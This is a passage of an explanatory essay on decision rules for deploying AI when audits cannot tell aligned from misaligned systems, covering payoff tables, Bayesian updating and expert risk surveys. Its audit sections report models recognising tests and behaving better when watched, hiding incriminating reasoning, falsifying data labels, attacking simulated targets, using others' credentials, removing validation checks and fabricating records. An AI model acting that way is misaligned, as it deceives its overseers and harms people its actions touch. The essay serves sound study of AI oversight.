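# Decision rules for AI deployment when no credible prior on misalignment exists

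## The deployment decision when audits cannot tell an aligned system from a misaligned one

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options when their outcomes depend on unknown facts. The best known rule, expected utility, assigns a value and a probability to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities and judges each option only by its worst possible outcome. A year later Leonard Savage, who thought Wald's rule too pessimistic, proposed judging each option by how far it can fall short of the best one available. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, compare these rules and note that decision theory does not rank them.

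An advanced AI system is misaligned if its effective goals conflict with those of the people deploying it. Developers train these systems on data rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot look up a system's goals. They rely on audits, which test, usually before release, how the system behaves when it has a chance to deceive its users, break a restriction or sabotage a task. Suppose the audit gives much the same result whether or not the system is misaligned, and informed people disagree about how likely misalignment was to begin with. The developer, or a regulator with the power to block the release, still has to decide, and different decision rules can then recommend different choices given the same facts.

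### The options and their payoffs

A small example shows the disagreement. The decision-maker has three options. Full deployment gives all customers the system with its full abilities. Restricted deployment gives it to fewer users, with fewer permissions and closer monitoring. Withholding keeps it off the market. The outcome of each option depends on the state of the world, which the decision-maker does not control. Here the two possible states are that the system is aligned or that it is misaligned, and p is the probability that it is misaligned.

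| Option | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +100 | −10,000 |
| Restricted deployment | +30 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative rather than estimated, and serve only to make the decision rules give different recommendations. Zero represents the world without the system. Restriction gives up 70% of the benefit and removes 90% of the harm. The −10,000 is best read as an average over what a misaligned system might do, since some misaligned systems would presumably never get the chance to do much. Misalignment also comes in degrees, which the two columns don't show.

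The table assumes that withholding the system keeps the world safe, but a developer with a close competitor may doubt that. In the competitor variant, a rival deploys a similar system whatever the developer does. This variant omits restricted deployment for simplicity.

| Option | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +100 | −10,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | −9,950 |

Holding back now saves only 50 units in the bad state, compared with 10,000 before. The smaller saving depends on the rival's system being misaligned whenever the developer's is, which is plausible if both companies train in similar ways and less so otherwise. It also depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the developer does, though in practice one company's restraint might influence the other's decision.

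Before applying any contested rule, a decision-maker can discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option, provided that identifying the dominated options requires no resources. The test eliminates none of the three options here. Full deployment is best if the system is aligned and worst if it is misaligned, while withholding is worst if it is aligned and best if it is misaligned. Restricted deployment beats withholding in the aligned state and full deployment in the misaligned state. A lottery between full deployment and withholding doesn't dominate restricted deployment either. Giving full deployment a 30% chance matches restricted deployment's +30 in the aligned state but averages −3,000 in the misaligned state. The test also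 eliminates nothing in the competitor variant, where each option does best in one state.

Dominance depends on which states the decision-maker lists. A developer convinced that its system is aligned in effect lists only one state, and in that state full deployment dominates every other option. Dominitz and Manski use Manski's term "incredible certitude" for strong belief without a credible foundation, and they warn that too short a list of states makes reasonable options look dominated. They also warn that someone who ignores credible information and lists every conceivable state will fail to rule out options that should be ruled out.

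### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

How much a decision-maker knows about p determines which rules are usable. Under risk, the evidence supports a definite probability for each state, as it does for an insurer who covers house fires. Under deep uncertainty, the decision-maker can describe the possible outcomes but has no justification for any single probability. Economists also call this ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty. Under ignorance even the list of outcomes is incomplete, because something may happen that nobody has thought of. (Some textbooks use "ignorance" more loosely, for any choice without probabilities.)

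The running example is a case of deep uncertainty. The states and payoffs are specified, but the evidence is consistent with every value of p from 0.1% to 10%. These values form the set of priors, where a prior is the probability someone assigns to a state before seeing new evidence. One informed person may hold a prior of 0.1% and another 10%, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Real deployments surely involve some ignorance too, and no table can represent it. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory is about "known unknowns", and the decision-maker has to list the possible states in advance. A rule that performs well across the states in the table may perform badly in a state that isn't listed.

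### What an uninformative audit is

An audit helps to the extent that it moves p, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of misalignment divided by the probability of alignment:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the audit result if the system is misaligned, divided by its probability if the system is aligned. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of misalignment unchanged, while a ratio well below 1 lowers them substantially and a ratio well above 1 raises them substantially.

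Suppose 99% of aligned systems and 98% of misaligned systems pass an audit. For someone who starts with a probability of misalignment of p = 10%, the odds of misalignment are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, which lowers p to 9.9%. A fail multiplies them by 0.02/0.01, or 2, which raises p to 18%.

| Result | Chance if misaligned | Chance if aligned | Likelihood ratio | p, starting from 10% | p, starting from 0.1% |
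|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 9.9% | 0.099% |
| Fail | 2% | 1% | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |

So failing this audit carries some information and passing it carries almost none. However often aligned systems pass, a pass is reassuring only if misaligned systems rarely do. For a pass to lower someone's probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.1%, misaligned systems would have to pass less than about 0.9% of the time. The audit also does not settle disagreements. The table shows that after a pass, the person who began at 10% still considers misalignment about a hundred times as probable as the person who began at 0.1% does.

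Repeating the audit would probably add little evidence. If the runs were independent, a hundred passes in a row would lower p from 10% to about 3.9%, but they are unlikely to be independent. Whatever lets a misaligned system pass the first time, such as recognising the test, will probably let it pass again, and then the later passes add nothing to the first. Econometricians call this an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski discuss it for surveys in which many people do not answer, where a larger survey with the same response rate leaves the same gap in what is known. Only a different kind of data or a credible assumption will narrow it.

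### How informative present audits are

Nobody can measure the 98% figure directly, because that would require audit results from a set of systems already known to be misaligned in the relevant way. Researchers have measured a related property called evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A misaligned system with this ability could behave well only during tests, and its pass rate would then approach that of an aligned system.

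Current models can tell evaluations from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly drawn evaluation as more test-like than a randomly drawn real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. Because the models were questioned directly, Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real sessions came from public collections and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

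A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, can provide evidence that it recognises a test unprompted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had spent three days with a near-final version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo ran the model through six environments designed to elicit strategic deception and sabotage. At the "max" reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples contained reasoning about being in a test. At the "xhigh" setting, 41.1% did, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Misbehaviour was rare. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, citing the awareness figures and the short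 testing window. In Bayesian terms, it judged the likelihood ratio of a good result to be not far from 1.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned the test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. In October 2025 Anthropic held back the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it expected that the model recognised the scenarios even where its reasoning did not mention it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Counting mentions therefore gives a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in its Mythos 5 model were "significant, and not always verbalized".

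Reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable way to audit it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that the model controls the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating material in it. Most of these findings come from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. Astra also scored better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, but scores could rise either because the model improved or because its misconduct became harder to see. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

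Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is divided. In the most direct experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added one sentence to a task's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took an illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, similarly found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the rest. Overall, though, the benchmark found that suspicion does not systematically influence outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for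 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence against a consistent effect. Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's remark that it is in a test has little effect on what it does next, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. On 3 November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a comparison of how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised logs of real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their interpretation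 of the test's purpose mattered most. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of runs where they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trap. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample.

In the example, a fail may therefore be uninformative too. If one more aligned system in every hundred failed because it misread the purpose of the audit, aligned and misaligned systems would both fail 2% of the time, and a fail would leave p at 10%.

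However, a good deal of evidence shows that audits do catch problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra into simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on simulated open-source projects, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute could not determine how much Astra acted this way because it believed, correctly, that the targets were not real. OpenAI has also given AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae, those agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them and fabricating records.

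Such hunts show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs in real use, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes in its account of the same OpenAI post. A search thorough enough to find some fault in every system has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does an audit that every system passes.

To measure how often the models misbehave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks, letting each model continue from the same point. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, so OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags. This is decent evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in ordinary coding work, although the filter cannot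 remove tasks where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

It is much weaker evidence about the state with the loss of 10,000. OpenAI traces most of the misbehaviour it finds in coding to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, which a model has no particular reason to hide. Its monitor has a higher grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and no real case has reached it. An aligned system would produce that record, but so would a misaligned one that was waiting or that the monitor could not read. The audits are therefore fairly informative about careless conduct, but a system with concealed goals might still pass them at a rate like the example's 98%. Access to a model's internals may eventually help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act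 differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users, though they had built the model themselves and knew what to look for.

In 2026 Anthropic revised its overall judgement in the way the arithmetic would suggest, raising its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company discussed the change in its Risk Report of August 2026 and attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It raised the rating even though it had been reporting favourable alignment results for its newer models.

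### What would make a prior credible

If the audit barely changes p, the decision depends on the prior, so it matters whether anyone can defend that prior. Three things could make it credible: a base rate from comparable cases, a validated model of the system, or agreement among informed people who formed their views largely independently.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the support available for claims about a system changes with access to it. Engineers can check claims about a fully testable machine directly. When a system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively, they can check some claims and have to extrapolate the rest. A reactor or aircraft that exists only on paper still has predecessors, tested components and mature theory behind it, and licensing authorities routinely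 make high-stakes decisions on that basis. For a system without precedent, the support consists of analogies, the history of loosely comparable transitions and theoretical argument, and the only check on these is the quality of the reasoning. Engineers can partly test a new AI model's everyday conduct, but for claims about whether it has concealed goals that would show only after deployment, the available support is much closer to that for an unprecedented system.

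Developers can count flagged actions per thousand tasks, but no one knows how many systems in a comparable series turned out to be misaligned with catastrophic results, so there is no base rate for that event. There is also no tested model for predicting it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute the uncertainty about AI risk partly to the lack of historical data and partly to developers building these systems by fitting enormous numbers of parameters to data, which leaves them without a blueprint from which to predict behaviour. They expect this to last as long as developers keep using the present approach.

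Agreement is the last of the three and the weakest, because people can agree for bad reasons. It is also missing here, because published probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than the hundredfold range in the example. There are serious arguments for picking a number from the range anyway and computing with it, but other people could reasonably choose a different number given the same evidence.

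## Expected utility and the disputed probability of misalignment

Expected utility cannot choose among the three options until someone supplies a single value of p. The calculation for each option is then:

expected utility = (1 − p) × payoff if aligned + p × payoff if misaligned

The expected utility is 100 − 10,100p for full deployment, 30 − 1,030p for restricted deployment, and 0 for withholding. The rule therefore favours full deployment when p is below 70/9,070 (about 0.77%), restricted deployment from there to 30/1,030 (about 2.9%), and withholding above that. The set of priors runs from 0.1% to 10%, so people who all follow this rule can end up choosing any of the three options.

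| p | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 29.0 | 0 | Full deployment |
| 1% | −1.0 | 19.7 | 0 | Restricted deployment |
| 10% | −910 | −73 | 0 | Withholding |

Moving from restricted to full deployment gains 70 if the system is aligned and loses 9,000 if it is misaligned, so the move raises expected utility only if alignment is at least 129 times as probable as misalignment. Moving from withholding to restricted deployment gains 30 or loses 1,000, which requires a factor of about 33. Larger losses lower the thresholds, which are the probabilities of misalignment below which each move is worthwhile. If the two losses were ten times as great, the thresholds would be about 0.08% for full deployment and 0.3% for restricted deployment, and full deployment would not be best for anyone whose estimate falls in the disputed range.

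In the competitor variant, where a rival deploys regardless, deploying yields 100 more than withholding if the system is aligned and 50 less if it is misaligned. Expected utility therefore favours deployment whenever p, the probability of misalignment, is below two-thirds. All the estimates in the disputed range fall below that threshold, so everyone who holds one agrees on deploying, and the argument shifts from p to whether the rival would really go ahead.

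The uninformative audit can change the decision only for people whose initial probability of misalignment is near a threshold. For example, a failing result would raise someone's probability from 0.5% to about 1%, so they would choose restricted rather than full deployment.

### Published probabilities of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

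The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures, collected in May and June 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It defines a catastrophe by its death toll and gives separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

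The same institute ran a months-long tournament in late 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

| Respondents | Event | Estimates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
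| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% | AI as Normal Technology |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% | AI as Normal Technology |

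Estimates vary widely around the medians. Across three versions of the AI Impacts question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists individual estimates from 0% to almost 100%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun at the bottom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky near the top. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much people know about the main safety arguments, and part to whether they see AI as a tool that people control or an agent that they may not control.

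Estimates also vary with the time horizon and the scenario, so a probability without a date or scenario is hard to use. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, the median expert gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. In the slow scenario, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

Question wording also affects the estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, and in 2023 the median was 5% or 10% depending on the version. One version, reproduced in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That category includes outcomes other than extinction, and the answers leave out any doubt about whether such machines will arrive.

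Wording has a larger effect on the survey's answers about timing. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers in the latest round gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042. For machines able to take over every occupation, which sounds similar, the date was 2098. The organisers are unsure why the gap is so large, but it suggests that many respondents form their estimates on the spot.

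In September 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the same risk above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing such figures.

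Policy preferences cannot replace an estimate of the probability of misalignment. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI. Someone might hold that view while putting the probability at 20%, or at 1% if they expect the loss to be severe enough.

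### From catastrophe to one misaligned system

None of these figures is an estimate of p, because the surveys concern a catastrophe caused by any AI system over years or decades, possibly through misuse or accident, whereas p concerns the goals of one particular system. Deriving an estimate of p from these figures takes two steps.

Suppose someone accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and expects fifty comparable deployments before then, each with an equal and independent chance of causing it. Each deployment then has about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. But a misaligned system may never have an opportunity to do serious damage. If only one misaligned system in twenty would cause a catastrophe, p is about 2%. Someone who uses 0.1% for p will choose full deployment, while someone who uses 2% will choose restricted deployment. The fifty and the twenty are invented, and I know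 of no good way to measure them.

 

Independence is doubtful too, since systems trained in similar ways presumably share faults.

Forecasts also reflect how forecasters expect people to respond to the danger. Some members of the 2026 panel thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A regulator cannot cite a low forecast that assumes such rules as a reason not to impose them. The decision requires the probability of harm if the system is deployed, which the surveys did not measure.

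### Combining two experts

A decision-maker who consults several experts must combine their estimates into one, and the method can determine the decision. Suppose two equally qualified experts put p at 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, which favours withholding. The experts' odds of misalignment are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. Taking the geometric mean of these odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 1 to 95, or a p of 1.04%, which favours restricted deployment.

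| Pooling method | Experts at 0.1% and 10% | Experts at 0.0001% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 5.05%, withholding | 5.00%, withholding |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.04%, restricted deployment | 0.03%, full deployment |

The last column shows how an extremely optimistic estimate affects each method. When the lower estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls far enough to favour full deployment. If any expert gives a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

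The ordinary average suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the experts is right and gives each an even chance, because averaging their probabilities is then the same as averaging the expected utilities. The geometric mean handles new evidence better. If both experts see the system fail the audit and double their odds, pooling before the update gives the same answer as pooling after it. With the ordinary average, pooling before the update gives 9.6% and pooling after it gives 9.2%. Neither method is right when the experts hold different evidence, since the decision-maker should then combine the evidence instead of the probabilities.

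The choice of summary statistic has affected published estimates. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. That argument seems weak for a single deployment decision, because expected utility depends on the mean of p, and a small chance that p is high contributes most of the expected loss.

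Unequal weights raise the same difficulty. With ordinary averaging, the example favours full deployment if the pessimistic expert gets less than about 7% of the weight, and withholding if that expert gets more than about 28%. Weights would naturally come from track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor show in AI as Normal Technology why track records fail for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A decision-maker can also keep the whole range of estimates instead of pooling them, which requires a different decision rule.

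### Equal probabilities for unknown states

Someone who distrusts every expert may turn to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. With two states, p is 50%. Restricted deployment then has an expected utility of −485 and full deployment −4,950, so withholding is easily the best option.

If every state is given equal probability, the probability of misalignment, p, depends on how the decision-maker divides up the possibilities, even when the evidence is the same. Splitting "misaligned" into careless systems and systems with concealed goals gives three states and raises p from 50% to 67%. Listing a hundred kinds of goal that training might produce, only one of which conflicts with the developer's, lowers p to 1%.

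*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, provides a less artificial example of the problem. It describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

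*What Are the Odds?* (2025), a commentary on this model, argues that indifference gives a higher figure because of how the four layers are related. For example, the process has five possible endings, one for each survival story and one for catastrophe, and assigning them equal probabilities puts catastrophe at 20%. Grouping the endings into survival and catastrophe puts it at 50%. Adding a fifth layer of protection to the original calculation halves its result to about 3%. Indifference is defensible where a symmetry in the world determines the cases, as with the faces of a die, but nothing comparable determines the right list of ways to survive AI.

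### The case for one probability

The classic argument for using a single probability comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which starts from preferences rather than beliefs. Savage assumed that a rational person can rank any two options, that these rankings are transitive, and that the person chooses between two options by ignoring any state in which both have the same result (the sure-thing principle). He proved that someone whose preferences meet these conditions and a few more technical ones chooses as if maximising expected utility with one definite probability for each state.

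In principle, an interviewer could find the decision-maker's probability of misalignment, p, by offering a choice between two bets for the same prize. One wins if the system turns out to be misaligned, and the other wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The interviewer raises the share of red balls until the decision-maker switches to the urn bet. The share at that point is p.

Critics can dispute Savage's conditions. The first assumption fails if a decision-maker prefers the urn when 15% of the balls are red and the bet on misalignment when 0.05% are, but has no settled preference in between. Supporters of risk-weighted expected utility reject the sure-thing principle so that they can give bad outcomes extra weight. Savage's result also does not favour one probability over another, since someone who assigns misalignment a probability of 0.1% and someone who assigns it 10% can both satisfy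 every condition.

Sure-loss arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, support a similar conclusion through betting. Suppose someone would pay 6 for a ticket worth 100 if the system is misaligned, and 97 for a ticket worth 100 if it is aligned. Buying both costs 103 and returns 100 either way. Only prices that behave like probabilities rule out such losses. But the argument works only if the person will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. A cautious person could offer to buy the first ticket for no more than 0.1 and sell it for no less than 10, and nobody could turn those offers into a guaranteed loss.

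A more practical argument is that the decision cannot wait for a credible probability, and withholding deployment also has drawbacks. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities, drawn from the qualitative judgement of experts, are common and unavoidable in risk management. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. There were no large statistical trials. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. With the payoffs in the running example, the managers' figure would favour full deployment and the engineers' figure would favour restricted deployment, so even a rough estimate of p can be worth having.

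Probabilities also let someone who partly doubts an argument lower their confidence in its conclusion without rejecting it. For example, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) grants that a philosophical objection to the case for existential risk may be correct, and concludes that the objection lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

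Anyone who chooses full deployment acts as if p were below 0.77% only if they are following expected utility. Someone following another rule could make the same choice without holding any view about p, so the need to act does not by itself require an estimate of p.

### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by generalising from past cases, deriving the number from a trusted theory, or asking others to trust their judgement. AI lacks the base rate and tested model that the first two need. Asteroid impacts have both, since scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small strikes to the frequency of large ones. For AI that leaves judgement, and forecasters' track records are uninformative about rare events.

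They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also discourages forecasts of zero, because it imposes an infinite penalty if the event then happens. They acknowledge possible biases in the other direction but find those less persuasive.

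Their main objection is political. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and an unjustified probability is such a belief. They do not object to companies using forecasts privately, so their objection applies to the regulator in the example and much less to the developer.

Price instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the risk, because he holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. This seems to me the central disagreement between them, but expected utility does not need either presumption about the burden of proof.

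The payoffs already include the harm from a mistaken deployment, which is why full deployment requires p to be below 0.77% rather than just below 50%. They could also include the loss of liberty from a mistaken restriction, which would raise the thresholds.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on the essay asked why such policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. In the example, no option does good in both cases. Withholding achieves nothing when p is negligible, and both kinds of deployment do harm on average when p is 10%.

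Another complaint is that nobody can show such a number to be wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. If humanity survives the next decade, that would still be consistent with a 10% chance of extinction in that period, and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

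Dominitz and Manski give a more general reason for caution. By what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions but make them less believable. Choosing a prior is a strong assumption, and they think it often has little credible basis. Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for disputes in which each side defends an unsupported number, and it describes the dispute over p rather well. Dominitz and Manski recommend that researchers start from weak assumptions and strengthen them step by step to see how each addition changes the conclusions. In the example, a developer does not need to defend p = 1%, because evidence that p lies between 0.77% and 2.9% would be enough to choose restricted deployment. The available evidence does not support even that range.

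### Very large losses and very small probabilities

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability of misalignment needed to rule out deployment, and if the loss has no limit, that threshold falls to zero. Some people count extinction as an extremely large loss because it also prevents all future lives. If they treat the loss as infinite, any positive probability of misalignment rules out deployment when withholding carries no such risk. But withholding may also carry some chance of extinction, for instance if a less careful rival deploys its own system, and if both options have an infinite expected loss, the rule cannot rank them.

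A finite loss can cause a similar problem. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens an enormous harm if they refuse. However improbable the threat, the stranger can name a harm large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. Price considers this a reasonable objection to his principle but irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This holds in the example, where the lowest prior is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody can tell whether the claimed probabilities deserve belief, and that a forecaster who says 1% may be overstating a risk of one in a million. Some regulators avoid the problem by disregarding probabilities below a de minimis threshold.

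In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that infinite expected losses can arise outside thought experiments like Pascal's mugging. His dismal theorem concerns climate change. When data are limited, the probability of more extreme warming may fall more slowly than the harm rises, making the expected loss infinite.

The −10,000 in the example is an average over what a misaligned system might do. Suppose the loss is instead 10,000 with probability one-half, 20,000 with probability one-quarter, 40,000 with probability one-eighth, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds 5,000 to the average loss, so the average is infinite. If the probabilities started at two-thirds and each was a third of the one before, the average would be 20,000. The decision therefore depends on how fast the probabilities of the worst outcomes decline, which nobody can observe. Setting a maximum loss makes the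 average finite, but when the probabilities decline slowly, the average depends heavily on the maximum chosen.

Very low estimates of p have a different weakness, which is that the argument behind them may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a probability of catastrophe really gives that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

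P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is, the full probability is about one in a million. Almost all of that probability comes from the possible flaw in the argument.

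The same formula applies to a safety argument for an AI system. Suppose a developer's argument implies that p is 0.01%, but p would be 10% if the argument were flawed. Full deployment is best only if the chance of a flaw is below about 7.6%, which is a demanding standard. Ord and colleagues cite research that found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from two leading journals, although most were rounding or transcription errors that would not overturn a conclusion. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, p is about 1% and restricted deployment is best.

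A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, have only a 1% chance of both being flawed, which brings p down to about 0.11% and makes full deployment best again. Two arguments that both rely on the model's chain of thought would not be independent. Ord and colleagues note that the correction also works in the other direction, so someone who is almost certain of catastrophe should lower their estimate to allow for a mistake.

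### Two models that take the probabilities as given

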